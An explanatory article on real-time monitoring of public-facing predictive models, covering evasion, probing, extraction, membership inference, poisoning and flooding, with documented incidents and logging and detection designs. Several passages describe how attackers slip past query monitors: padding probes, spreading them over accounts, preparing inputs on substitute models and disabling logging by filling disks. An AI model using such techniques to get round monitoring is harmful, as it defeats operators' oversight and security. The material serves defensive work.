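# Real-time security monitoring of public-facing predictive models

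## What is exposed when a predictive model faces the public

A predictive model takes an input and returns a label, a score or a forecast. Examples include spam filters, fraud detectors, credit scorers and the software that decides whether an uploaded photograph may appear on a website. Developers train the model on past examples and then run it on new inputs. The model is public-facing if people outside the organisation can send it requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Real-time security monitoring means checking the requests and answers for signs of deliberate abuse, soon enough to change what the sender receives next.

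Monitoring a public-facing predictive model differs from ordinary computer security because people can abuse the model without breaking in. A fraudster can learn which transactions a bank's detector lets through by submitting transactions. Each request, on its own, may look like an honest customer's.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for these abuses. Its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; AI 100-2 E2025), divides AI systems into predictive and generative ones. Generative models produce text, images or code, but they can also do predictive work, such as judging whether a review is favourable, so the distinction depends partly on the task. Some attacks, including data poisoning and model extraction, apply to both kinds of system.

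The taxonomy then groups attacks by what the attacker wants. An integrity attack makes the model give wrong answers that suit the attacker. An availability attack keeps other users from getting timely answers, and a privacy attack extracts restricted information about the training data or the model. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on what the system will produce. An attacker has little to gain from misuse of this kind if the model can only answer "allow" or "block".

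Vassilev and colleagues also list six capabilities an attacker might have. An outsider attacking a public model normally has two of them, the ability to query the model and read its answers, and control over the inputs. If the operator retrains the model on user-supplied material, the outsider also gains some control over the training data. Outsiders usually know nothing about the model's internals. NIST calls attacks under those conditions black-box attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues rate them the most practical kind because they need only the interface that exists for normal use.

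### The path of a query

The running example is an invented image content filter, and all its figures are invented too. Websites and apps pay to send it the pictures their users upload, and it returns "allow" or "block" for each one. A query is one request and its answer. The filter has 20,000 client accounts and handles 1,000,000 queries a day, an average of 50 per account, or nearly 12 a second across the whole service.

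Suppose a user of a second-hand marketplace uploads a photograph of a lamp. The marketplace's server sends the picture to the filter's API with a key that identifies the marketplace's account. The API checks the key, shrinks the picture to a standard size and passes it to the model as a grid of numbers. The model computes a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the picture is to break the rules. Software around the model compares the score with a cut-off, say 0.8, and turns it into a label. The API sends back the label, with or without the score, and the marketplace publishes the photograph.

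*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a chapter of an online guide to secure AI systems, mentions models behind an API, on a device, and inside a larger software pipeline. Where a model runs affects monitoring, because the operator may never see queries to a copy on somebody's phone.

From the label alone, an outsider learns only which side of the cut-off a picture fell on. The score gives away more. If a seller of banned goods changes a few pixels and the score drops from 0.95 to 0.93, the filter still blocks the picture, but the seller now knows that the change helped. An attacker who repeats this over many small changes is estimating the slope of the score function $s$ at the picture $x$, one direction $e$ at a time:

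$$\frac{s(x + h e) - s(x)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is the size of the change. The attacker then alters the picture in the directions that lower the score fastest. NIST calls these attacks score-based. Withholding the score makes attacks harder but does not prevent them, because decision-based attacks use only the labels. In a typical decision-based attack, the attacker starts with a picture that the filter allows and changes it step by step towards the banned picture, keeping it just on the "allow" side of the boundary.

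An outsider can also learn from how long the filter takes to answer. For example, if the filter stores its answers for pictures it has already scored, an unusually quick reply suggests that somebody has sent that picture before. NIST's glossary uses the term "side channel" for information that leaks through features of a program such as its execution time or memory use.

How much of this an outsider sees depends on how they reach the model. The account holder receives everything in the API's reply, while the marketplace's user sees only whether the photograph appears and how soon. But that user can upload many pictures, and each query reaches the filter under the marketplace's key.

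### The abuses

Evasion is altering an input so that the model misjudges it in the attacker's favour. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A seller of illegal knives might add faint speckle to a photograph until the filter allows it, although anyone would still see a knife. Real attacks can be much cruder. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or using pictures of somebody else. They also describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the model had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation.

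Probing is sending a series of queries to learn how to fool a model, copy it or extract data from it. The knife seller who uploads the same photograph forty times, cropping it slightly differently each time, is probing. NIST's index has no entry for probing because it is a step towards some other attack. According to the taxonomy, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. At the content filter's average of 50 queries a day per account, an attacker could send 1,000 queries in 20 days from one account, or in one day from 20 accounts. Either way, the attacker would be hard to detect by volume, as 1,000 queries is only 0.1% of a day's traffic.

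Model extraction means training a copy of a model on the original's outputs. A rival firm could send the filter a large collection of stock photographs, record the labels and scores, and train its own filter on them without paying anyone to label the pictures. Unauthorised extraction from a generative model is called adversarial distillation. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that exact extraction is impossible, but a copy can perform about as well as the original at the same task, which is probably all the rival wants. A copy also helps with evasion, because the attacker can test altered inputs on it in private and send only the finished one to the real service. Researchers did roughly this to the email security firm Proofpoint, training a shadow model and using what they learned from it to get past the real system.

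Membership inference is working out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set has learned the diagnosis. The attack exploits the fact that models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones. In its simplest form the attacker computes the loss $\ell$, a measure of how far the model's answer $f(x)$ for the record $x$ lies from the true answer $y$, and guesses that the record was in the training set if

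$$\ell(f(x), y) < \tau$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is the average loss on training examples. With the common logarithmic loss, a record whose true label gets a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and one whose true label gets 0.70 has a loss of about 0.36. If $\tau$ were 0.1, the attacker would guess that only the 0.99 record was a training record. The guess can be wrong, since some new records are simply easy. Versions that need only the label exist here too.

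Model inversion uses a model's answers to reconstruct what its training examples look like. Against a face-recognition model, an attacker could start from a plain grey image, keep whichever changes raise the score for one named employee, and end up with a rough likeness of her. The result resembles the training images of that class without reproducing any of them, and NIST classifies the attack as data reconstruction. The term can mislead because O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, a practitioner's post on attacks against ordinary business models, uses "inversion" to mean training a surrogate on a model's predictions, which NIST calls extraction.

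Poisoning is corrupting the data a model learns from. Outsiders can do it whenever the operator retrains on what users send in. Suppose clients of the content filter can report wrongly blocked pictures, and the operator retrains on those reports every week. A group of accounts that keeps reporting blocked knife pictures as mistakes may then teach the next version to let them through. Attackers have tried this against Gmail, sending millions of emails to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious messages would get past it.

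How much control an attacker has over a model depends on the feedback used to update it. NIST (2026), in a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, gives the example of a hiring tool that screens CVs from the public and that the employer updates after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. Applicants supply the inputs but the employer supplies the outcomes, so an attacker has less control than they would if the public could report mistakes with a button.

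Flooding means sending so many requests that legitimate users wait for their answers or get none. Ten million queries to the content filter in an hour would be about 240 times its normal rate. If a client's app publishes any picture that gets no answer within two seconds, the flood also lets banned pictures through, so an attack on availability can result in evasion. Attackers can also slow the service with fewer requests by using what NIST's taxonomy calls energy-latency attacks, in which they build inputs that make the model compute for longer and use more power than a normal query does.

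### Drift and attack

Drift occurs when the world changes after a model is trained, without anyone intending to affect the model. The content filter, for example, might have been trained only on photographs and now receive a growing share of computer-made pictures, on which it makes mistakes more often. Operators look for drift by comparing recent inputs and scores with those from the training period, or by checking a sample of answers by hand, and they usually deal with it by retraining. Most model monitoring had this purpose when O'Reilly published its post, and the post's writer argued that monitoring should cover attacks as well. He presented his proposals as brainstorming and disclaimed any expertise in security, so they are better evidence of what practitioners thought was missing than of what works.

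In NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) divide monitoring after deployment into six categories. Two of these are functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended, and security monitoring, which looks for weakness to attacks and misuse. They wrote mainly about generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning, and the distinction applies easily to predictive models.

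Drift affects many accounts and shows up in totals, while an attack may involve only a handful of accounts behaving oddly. Suppose the content filter blocks 2 per cent of a million pictures on a normal day, or 20,000 pictures. If an attacker sends 1,000 more as probes and the filter blocks every one, the share blocked rises to about 2.1 per cent, which anyone watching that figure would take for ordinary variation.

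Drift and attacks overlap in places. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoning usually shows in the standard accuracy figures when it degrades the whole model, whereas poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs changes the model's answers only on those. Retraining to correct for drift can also give attackers an opportunity. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected can train the detector to overlook those signals in a later attack.

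### Timing and memory

Real-time monitoring checks a query before the answer goes out or moments afterwards. The alternative is to collect the records and review them later, for example every night. NIST's draft outline, from a project since renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, lists automated tools for real-time analysis and the review of audit records as separate controls, so an organisation could adopt either or both. A nightly review of the content filter would be in time to stop a rival who spends three weeks copying the model, but too late to stop a knife seller who finds a picture that passes after ten minutes of trying.

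A monitor can also be stateless, judging each query alone, or stateful, comparing each query with earlier ones. A stateless monitor at a lender might reject any application from a person aged 0 who has lived at the same address for 99 years. For stateful detection, the O'Reilly post suggests counting how many similar records have arrived within some span of time before each new one, and sending the request to a person for review if the count is above zero. That rule would not work well for the content filter, because hundreds of clients might send the same popular joke picture on the same afternoon. Keeping a separate count for each account would work better, but it would miss an attacker who spreads the queries over 20 accounts.

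Both kinds of detection can run live or overnight. Stateful detection needs more storage because the operator has to keep data from earlier queries for comparison. Exact matching fails when the attacker changes the picture slightly each time, so the post suggests reducing each record to a shorter set of numbers, with similar records getting similar numbers. The content filter would have to hold those numbers for 20 million pictures to connect the first and last of 1,000 probes spread over 20 days.

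## The case for monitoring in real time, and the case against

### The argument for watching queries

Programmers can usually find and correct mistakes in ordinary software. Comiter (2019) argued in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, that nobody can patch the weaknesses of machine learning models in the same way. A model extracts patterns from a finite set of examples, and the patterns are reliable only for inputs that vary in the ways the examples did. A good set of training photographs may show stop signs in sun, shade and darkness, but it cannot show every arrangement of tape that somebody might stick on one, and a few pieces in the right places may be enough to make the model classify a stop sign as a green light. This weakness exists even if the developers made no mistakes and nobody tampered with their data.

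Attempts to remove this weakness have mostly failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got past seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. The simplest method that measurably helps is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the results. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, tried it on a small image classifier. Without it, the classifier correctly labelled 93 per cent of unaltered pictures but only 2 per cent of those altered by an attacker with full access to the model. With it, accuracy rose to 52 per cent on altered pictures and fell to 83 per cent on unaltered ones. Developers can therefore reduce the weakness but not fix it, and doing so makes the model less accurate for honest users.

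Ordinary intrusion detection looks for events such as a stranger opening the model file, so it misses the knife seller, who only uploads photographs. Comiter wanted operators to watch for signs that somebody is working out an attack, which he called attack formulation. His example is a user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times. The user may be a developer testing new software, or an attacker trying different patterns until something gets through. Comiter did not explain how to tell them apart, but he concluded that operators must invest in the ability to do so and have a response plan ready.

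An average account at the hypothetical content filter sends a hundred queries in two days, so that number alone is little evidence of an attack. The content of the queries and the filter's replies might help distinguish an attacker from a developer. A developer would probably resend an identical file, whereas an attacker has to change something each time and would mostly get "block" in reply.

Patrick Hall, who wrote the O'Reilly post, gave an example of how the comparisons operators make to find drift could also reveal an attack. It uses a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs into end points called leaves. Suppose one leaf held 0.1 per cent of the training records but receives 75 per cent of the live records in one hour. Somebody may have found an input that works and be sending it repeatedly. A sudden change in the customers could conceivably produce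 the same pattern, and Hall claimed only that such a pattern could be evidence of an attack.

An attacker who needed only one query would leave the operator no time to respond. Eykholt and colleagues tested a score-based method called the Square attack, which succeeded in all 100 trials, after an average of 63 queries against the ordinary classifier and 72 against the hardened one. Successive queries were very similar. A detector that remembered the last 50 queries and raised an alarm at a near match caught the attack before it succeeded in 76 trials on the ordinary classifier and 87 on the hardened one. Hardening and monitoring seem to help each other here, because a model that is harder to fool makes the attacker send more queries, which gives the detector more chances to catch the attack.

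A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of queries. If a monitor recognises each probing query with probability $q$, and its successes are independent, an attacker who needs $n$ queries gets through unnoticed with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If the chance $q$ of flagging each query is 5 per cent, an attacker who needs 63 queries has about a 4 per cent chance of finishing undetected, while one who needs a single query has a 95 per cent chance. The 4 per cent figure is too low in practice, because a detector that misses one disguised picture will probably miss the next one too. Even so, a mediocre monitor can be useful against an attacker who has to make many queries, though even a fairly good one may be useless if the attacker already has an input that works.

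Attackers who suspect a monitor can hide their probes among innocent queries. Eykholt and colleagues tested this by inserting random pictures between the rounds of the attack. With 35 innocent rounds for every probing one, the detector still caught 67 of 100 Square attacks on the hardened classifier, but with longer gaps the attack nearly always succeeded. They replied that padding takes time and money and requires the attacker to guess the length of the detector's memory. That reply depends on having only one user, as in the experiment. The content filter receives nearly 12 pictures a second, so a shared memory of 50 pictures would turn over in about four seconds, and other customers' pictures would serve as padding. The operator would need a separate memory for each account, or a far larger shared one.

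### Attacks prepared elsewhere

Comiter himself supplied the best example against relying on query monitoring. In it, an air force trains a model to recognise an enemy's aircraft from their radar signatures, and protects the data and the model perfectly. The enemy can still record its own aircraft's signatures, train a similar model and use it to work out how to disguise its planes. The first sign of the attack is an aircraft that the real system misidentifies. Comiter thought this might be a poor use of AI.

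Attackers can get a private test model in other ways. Researchers found that inputs designed to fool one model often fool another that does the same job, so a model trained on similar data may be good enough. Some attackers can buy the model itself. Comiter pointed out that anyone who buys a self-driving car also gets the model on its computer, and he wanted manufacturers to use encryption to keep owners from examining it. If the content filter's operator sold a version that ran on phones, the knife seller could test a thousand pictures on his own phone and send the operator only one that passed.

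*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) continues the work on offline preparation by examining attacks that transfer to a malware detector in commercial use.

An attacker who prepares an input offline can't be sure it will work on the real model. If each prepared picture works with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, or between three and four if $p$ is 30 per cent. A monitor that waits for a hundred similar pictures would miss so few attempts, and lowering the threshold to three would flag many honest customers. The monitor has a better chance of catching an attacker who trains the substitute on the target's own answers, because collecting them takes many queries. An attacker with independent data doesn't need those queries. Eykholt and colleagues, otherwise enthusiastic about monitoring, accept that only a robust model helps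 against an input prepared in advance.

### Crude attacks

Another objection is that researchers have been defending against the wrong people. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that actual attackers use simple tactics rather than calculating how a model's score changes with its input (the gradient). The team included academics and employees of Meta, Norton and the AI security firm Robust Intelligence. They drew on three industry case studies and a review of recent research papers.

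Eykholt and colleagues summarise a case study of spam detection at Facebook, where the model that classifies content comes late in a long series of defences, many of which deal with automation and improper access. Somebody who tries to create a thousand accounts to test messages may never reach the model, because controls on account creation stop them first.

The phishing case, where the pages had got past a commercial detector, gives the most detail. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces a count of the tricks used in 100 pages that the company released. The most common were a change in the style of the company's name (25 pages) and a blurry logo (23). Sixteen pages left out the company's name, 13 had no logo, and 11 had a stretched one. Some pages used several tricks. Nobody asked the attackers what they intended, and a blurry logo might just be a bad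 copy. The pages also came from samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, so they don't include any that fooled it completely, which is where one would expect to find a skilled attacker's work.

Later, larger studies support most of this. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages collected between 2021 and 2023 and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Many attackers had simply removed the logo or changed its colour. Others exploited how the detectors work, for example by removing the login form that a detector looks for, which requires some knowledge of the target but no gradient calculations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is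 no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. Its argument applies only partly to public-facing models, because it relies on the fact that outsiders are not supposed to be able to query an intrusion detector.

The objection is convincing against a monitor that looks for the mathematical traces of a particular attack, but weaker against one that looks for repetition. A seller who crops a photograph forty times by hand produces a series of similar queries, just as a program would, and probably a longer one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* makes a related assumption, that attackers without gradients would try random changes and keep the best. A monitor that looks for repetition would still miss attackers who don't check whether their changes help. Somebody who blurs every logo out of habit sends one query per page and learns nothing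 from the detector, so the monitor has no learning to interrupt.

Comiter expected the technical barrier to attacking models to fall. He compared these attacks with deepfakes, realistic fake videos that became common once someone had packaged the method in an easy-to-use app. He predicted apps that would take a picture and return a version able to pass a given filter. Such an app would have to either query the filter many times, which would make query monitoring more valuable, or carry a copy of the filter, which would make query monitoring less valuable.

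### Retraining as an alternative

Felipe Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, calls frequent retraining "the only sustainable solution at scale". He is discussing models for decisions such as loans and card payments, where people have a financial reason to keep attacking them. Writing a special rule against each trick makes the system brittle, and the attackers find another trick. Almeida would keep a few guardrails to prevent disasters, accept that some attacks will succeed, and add those attacks to the training data for the next version. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar view of intrusion detectors, especially "dynamic" ones, whose owners keep updating them.

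Unlike monitoring, retraining can affect an attacker who prepared offline, because each new version makes the attacker's private copy of the model slightly more out of date. How much this helps depends on how far the new version differs from the old one. If most of the training data stays the same, a picture that fooled last week's model may well fool this week's, unless somebody has found it and added it to the training data with the right label.

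Almeida lists basic monitoring as a prerequisite for everything else he recommends, because without it an operator cannot tell that an attack is under way. His charts of input values and of business decisions, such as the share of loans refused, are cruder than a detector that compares individual queries, but they serve partly the same purpose. So he does not really offer retraining as a replacement for monitoring. He disagrees with monitoring's keener advocates about what engineers should work on next.

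Real-time monitoring can also respond faster than retraining. Suppose the content filter's operator retrains every Monday, and on Tuesday the knife seller finds a picture that gets past the filter. He can use it for six days and then start looking for another. A real-time monitor might stop him while he is still looking for the first one. Retraining on users' reports also leaves the model open to poisoning.

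### The price of monitoring

A monitor needs storage, computing power and staff. If one in 200 of the content filter's accounts set off an alarm each day, staff would have 100 alarms to check, which would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each. If nearly all the alarms are false, staff will soon stop taking them seriously, which Almeida calls alert fatigue.

Whether real-time monitoring is worth the expense depends on what an attack could do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats this as a question of organisational risk and relies on the design of the whole system and its processes for protection. For instance, a lender that has an employee read every large application before paying out has less need to catch applicants who are testing its model. Comiter reasoned that an attack on a social network's extremism filter would at worst make the filter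 useless, leaving the network no worse off than without one. That seems too optimistic, because the network may have dismissed its human moderators when it got the filter, though Comiter did want it to keep auditing content by hand.

He also described an advantage of monitoring at companies like the one that runs the content filter. When many businesses rent the same model, a picture that fools it works against all of them. But a single specialised provider can afford better protection than any of its clients could, and it sees the queries that an attacker has spread across several of them.

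Almeida suggests allowing one request for an insurance policy per month, or delaying a mortgage decision for some hours so that applicants find it harder to connect their inputs with the result. Both measures slow down an attacker who learns by trial and error, but they also inconvenience honest users, such as a customer who mistyped her income. Almeida leaves each business to judge whether the added security justifies the inconvenience. An accurate monitor could spare most customers these delays by restricting only suspicious accounts.

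Stateful detection also raises privacy concerns because it depends on keeping data from earlier queries, and privacy law restricts such records. Someone who uploads a picture of a lamp to a marketplace has probably never heard of the filter company that now holds a record of it. Security staff may want to keep everything for as long as possible, since a slow attack is visible only in old records. No retention policy can fully satisfy both them and the privacy officer.

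Comiter also raised a concern about civil liberties, which is that some people have good reasons to evade a model. For example, some members of China's Uighur minority wear specially patterned glasses to avoid face recognition. He was discussing protective techniques in general, but the concern applies to monitoring too. A method that helps a marketplace notice a knife seller testing ways to evade its model would also help a government notice a dissident doing the same.

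### Documented incidents

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. Its case studies include crimes and exercises by security researchers, who tend to document what they did. The accounts rarely include the number of queries, so any judgement about what a monitor would have shown is tentative.

Query monitoring would probably have helped most with Proofpoint's email filter. Eykholt and colleagues recount how researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint put its model's outputs in the headers of scanned emails, where any recipient could read them. The researchers sent a large number of emails and trained a shadow model on the outputs. A monitor could have detected this collection, particularly if the emails went to a few mailboxes or looked like test material. It would have been unlikely to detect the final email,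 crafted to evade the filter, because that email arrived like any other.

The leak is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-20634. Proofpoint could stop printing the scores, which counts slightly against the claim that nobody can patch these weaknesses. That change would make the model harder to copy, but it would be as easy to fool as before. The copying campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026 targeted generative models, which have to reveal their outputs to be useful.

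Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky ran a similar exercise against their own malware detector. They assumed a cloud service that receives features, which are numbers the user's computer calculates from a suspicious file. They labelled a collection of files with the service's answers, trained a substitute model on those labels, and used it to create malware that the detector missed. A monitor would have recorded the submissions, and an analyst might have questioned their volume, but a customer who scans an old archive also sends many unrelated files in a short time. The similarity test that worked on the Square attack would probably have found nothing, because collecting labels for a copy requires varied files.

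The best-known crime in the collection is a fraud against the Shanghai tax office's face recognition service. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people began the scheme in 2018 and collected $77 million by sending invoices from a fake company. They bought or found high-definition photographs, used an app to turn them into videos of moving faces, and fed these to the recognition system from a modified phone that bypassed the camera. Eykholt and colleagues call it closer to brute force than to a refined attack.

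Whether a monitor would have detected the fraud depends on where the model ran. Eykholt and colleagues treat it as part of the app on the phone, in which case the failed attempts may never have reached the tax office. Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, which reproduces the ATLAS record, describes the video as going to a recognition service. If that service ran on the tax office's computers, a monitor could have counted failed attempts per phone and looked for phones that sent several faces. A successful check, though, would have looked in the query log like a taxpayer proving who he was, so the invoices were perhaps a better place to look for the fraud.

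ATLAS gained a comparable case in 2025. In *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, Mitchell (2025) reports that a team at the biometrics company iProov used easily available software to put a false face into the video that a mobile app collects to check a new customer's identity, and the system accepted the face as live. This was a test, and Prompt Risk DB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification* describes the financial harm only as something the researchers could have caused. iProov's chief scientist told SecurityBrief US that there had been an "explosion" in ways of attacking identity checks over the previous year, but he gave no figures there, and his company sells protection against such attacks. A query monitor would register one applicant and one plausible face. It might help if the same person came back under ten names, but for a single impersonation,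 the operator would do better to check whether the video comes from the phone's camera.

The phishing pages studied by Apruzzese and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues are also real attacks, and far more numerous. A phisher puts a page on the web, where the detector finds it or somebody reports it, so there may be no account whose queries the operator could count. The operator could still compare new pages with old ones and notice the same fake bank page returning with a different logo.

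Real-time monitoring would not have detected one possible attack on Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to law enforcement agencies. Researchers at the security firm SpiderSilk found the company's source code and credentials on a misconfigured server that anyone could reach. An attacker could have used them to download information about the model, then tested disguises on a private copy for as long as he liked. No one is known to have done so, and the remedy was ordinary computer security.

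## What to record and where to place the monitor

### The log

An operator can find a pattern only in data that somebody kept. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of an AI security guide from a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, suggests logging the sender, the time, the input, any preprocessing, the model's version, the execution time, errors and the output, along with any filtering afterwards. For the content filter, each log entry might have these fields:

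| Field | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Account and API key | Repeated attempts through one client |
| Payment details | Several accounts with the same payer |
| Network address | Several accounts using the same machine |
| Time | Bursts, machine-like regularity, the order of a series |
| Picture, or a numerical summary of it | Small changes to one picture, or a sweep through many kinds of picture |
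| Answer | A run of "block" that ends in "allow" |
| Score | Progress towards the cut-off |
| Model version | Whether an answer changed because of an update |
| Execution time and errors | Inputs built to slow the model down, malformed test files |

The operator should log the score even if the API doesn't return it. If the knife seller's first ten pictures all get "block", the labels show only ten refusals, which a careless client could also get. If the scores are logged too, the operator can see them fall from 0.95 to 0.82 over those ten pictures, which shows that somebody is getting close to the cut-off of 0.8.

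The identity fields don't show which user sent a picture, because all the marketplace's users share its key and its server's network address. The operator could ask the marketplace to attach a scrambled user number to each picture, which would separate the knife seller from the lamp seller without naming either. *Baseline Security Controls*, from the US research organisation RAND, recommends a separate API token for each application, which would at least show which of a client's apps the probes came through.

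Payment and network records are more useful when combined with the content of the queries. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, added simulated groups of accounts that were copying a model to a log of real chatbot traffic. When the operator started with 30 per cent of a group's accounts, which it might have linked through a shared payment card, comparing queries identified 96 to 100 per cent of the group. These figures are probably optimistic, because Khilar set the alarm threshold on the weeks being tested and assumed that the operator knew the size of the group.

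### Summarising the input

One way to match slightly altered pictures is to compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input. Developers train the network so that the more alike two inputs are, the closer their lists are.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network $E$ that reduces a small picture to 256 numbers. Training used pairs of pictures. One pair, $x_i$ and $x_p$, looked alike, and the other, $x_j$ and $x_n$, did not. Writing $e = E(x)$ for the embedding of a picture, the training process reduced

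$$\lVert e_i - e_p \rVert^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \lVert e_j - e_n \rVert^2\right)$$

The first term is large if the similar pictures have distant embeddings. The second is above zero only if the embeddings of the dissimilar pictures are less than a chosen margin $m$ apart.

Chen and colleagues then tested an attacker who changed the brightness of each query to hide the resemblance between queries. With large changes, a monitor that used embeddings raised an average of 481 alarms per successful attack, compared with 60 for one that measured distances between raw pixels. With small changes, the two did almost equally well (264 and 263). Embeddings are therefore most useful against attackers who disguise their queries, at least while the embedding network stays secret. If the operator used a publicly available network, attackers could test their disguises in private.

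*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) used a different summary. The program rounds the pixel values coarsely, slides a window along them, and computes a hash of each window's contents, which is a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into its input. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint. When a picture is altered slightly, most of its windows stay the same, so its fingerprint shares many hashes with the original's. The operator also mixes a secret random value, called a salt, into every hash so that attackers can't predict the fingerprint.

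Fingerprints may work less well against the knife seller, who crops by hand, because nearly every pixel is different once the API has resized a cropped photograph. Li and colleagues detected every successful attack that shifted, rotated or zoomed its queries, but such attacks usually take hundreds or thousands of queries, which gives the monitor far more chances to find a match than the seller's forty crops do.

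### Signals for tabular models

A lender's model takes a row of figures such as age, income and years at an address. In a post for O'Reilly, Hall proposed several untested signals for monitoring models of this kind.

One useful thing to record is the number of similar recent queries, which Hall suggested storing as an extra model input (`num_similar_queries`). It is useless when the model is first trained, because no queries have arrived yet. Later, the operator could retrain the model to give unfavourable answers to rows with a high count. Having a person review those rows, which Hall also suggested, seems safer. With the retrained model, someone could get a stranger refused a loan by submitting copies of the stranger's application, and the lender would struggle to justify the refusal.

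Hall would also look for random inputs, because an attacker without real customer data might make up rows to train a copy of the model. To detect them, he would use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a row into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on genuine applications rebuilds those well but makes large errors on a row that combines, say, an age of 19 with 40 years at one address. Hall wanted the system to withhold predictions for such rows. This check would not catch an attacker who submits real records that were bought or stolen.

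Hall uses the term "activation analysis" for checks that compare what happens inside the model with what happened in training, such as the one on random-forest leaves. At a lender with 4,000 applications an hour, a leaf that held 0.1 per cent of the training data would normally receive about four. In Hall's example, it would receive 75 per cent, or 3,000. To detect this, the operator has to log which leaf each application reached or, for a neural network, how strongly its internal units responded. An attacker who sent one application an hour would raise the count from about four to five, too small a change for anyone to investigate.

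The operator can also run a simple, transparent model alongside the complex one. If the complex model approves a loan that the simple one would clearly refuse, Hall would record the incident and either use the more conservative answer or pass the application to an employee. But lenders buy complex models because they are sometimes right where simple ones are wrong. If the two models disagreed on 3 per cent of 10,000 applications a day, employees would have 300 to read. The comparison would also miss an input that caused both models to make the same mistake.

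Hall's last proposal is to train an autoencoder on the whole system's operating statistics, such as the number of predictions, response times, memory use and the number of people connected, rather than on individual queries. This could detect flooding or inputs designed to slow the model down, but not 1,000 probes among a million queries. Hall expected an alarm to show only that something was wrong, so the operator would still have to investigate the cause. These statistics contain almost nothing about any individual, so the operator can keep them for years.

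### Before the answer, beside it, or later

If the monitor runs before the answer goes out, the operator can refuse the query itself. That matters for the content filter because the marketplace publishes a picture as soon as it receives "allow". But this check also delays every query from honest users.

Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of summary affects that delay. Comparing one 224-by-224-pixel photograph with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes on a six-core server. Matching a fingerprint against 100,000 earlier ones took a few milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the time hardly grew with the collection, because the program looks up matching hashes in an index instead of checking every picture. For language models, *The Model's Tell* (2026) reports that a detector of attempts to extract information from the model's context adds 10.34 milliseconds. Someone waiting several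 seconds for a chatbot's reply would not notice that, but it would slow the content filter by a fifth if the filter normally answered in 50 milliseconds.

A check that runs before the model answers can leak information. If refusals take a different amount of time from ordinary answers, an attacker can time the replies to learn which probes the monitor recognised. The operator can prevent this by making every reply take the same length of time.

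A monitor beside the model receives a copy of each query while the model answers as usual. This adds almost no delay, but if the monitor flags a query, the operator can act only from the sender's next query onward. In an attack that takes 63 queries, failing to block one usually matters little, unless it is the one that succeeds. Chen and colleagues suggested that the operator might wait for a random number of further queries anyway before closing an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query set off the alarm.

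Operators who rent cloud computing may already have a log beside the model, but it may not be suitable for detecting attacks. *Data capture* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a feature that records a model's inputs and outputs for training, debugging and monitoring. Customers choose what percentage of requests to sample. A 10 per cent sample is enough to measure drift, but it would keep about six of the 63 queries in an attack, and the chance of keeping both queries in any given similar pair is 1 per cent.

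AWS's *Capture data from real-time endpoint* also warns that recording stops when the disk is nearly full, so that the model can keep responding to requests. This is sensible for most customers, but an attacker who could fill the disk with large files might be able to stop the recording. The same page says that Model Monitor, the AWS service that compares captured data with a baseline, closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, so new customers need another tool for the comparison.

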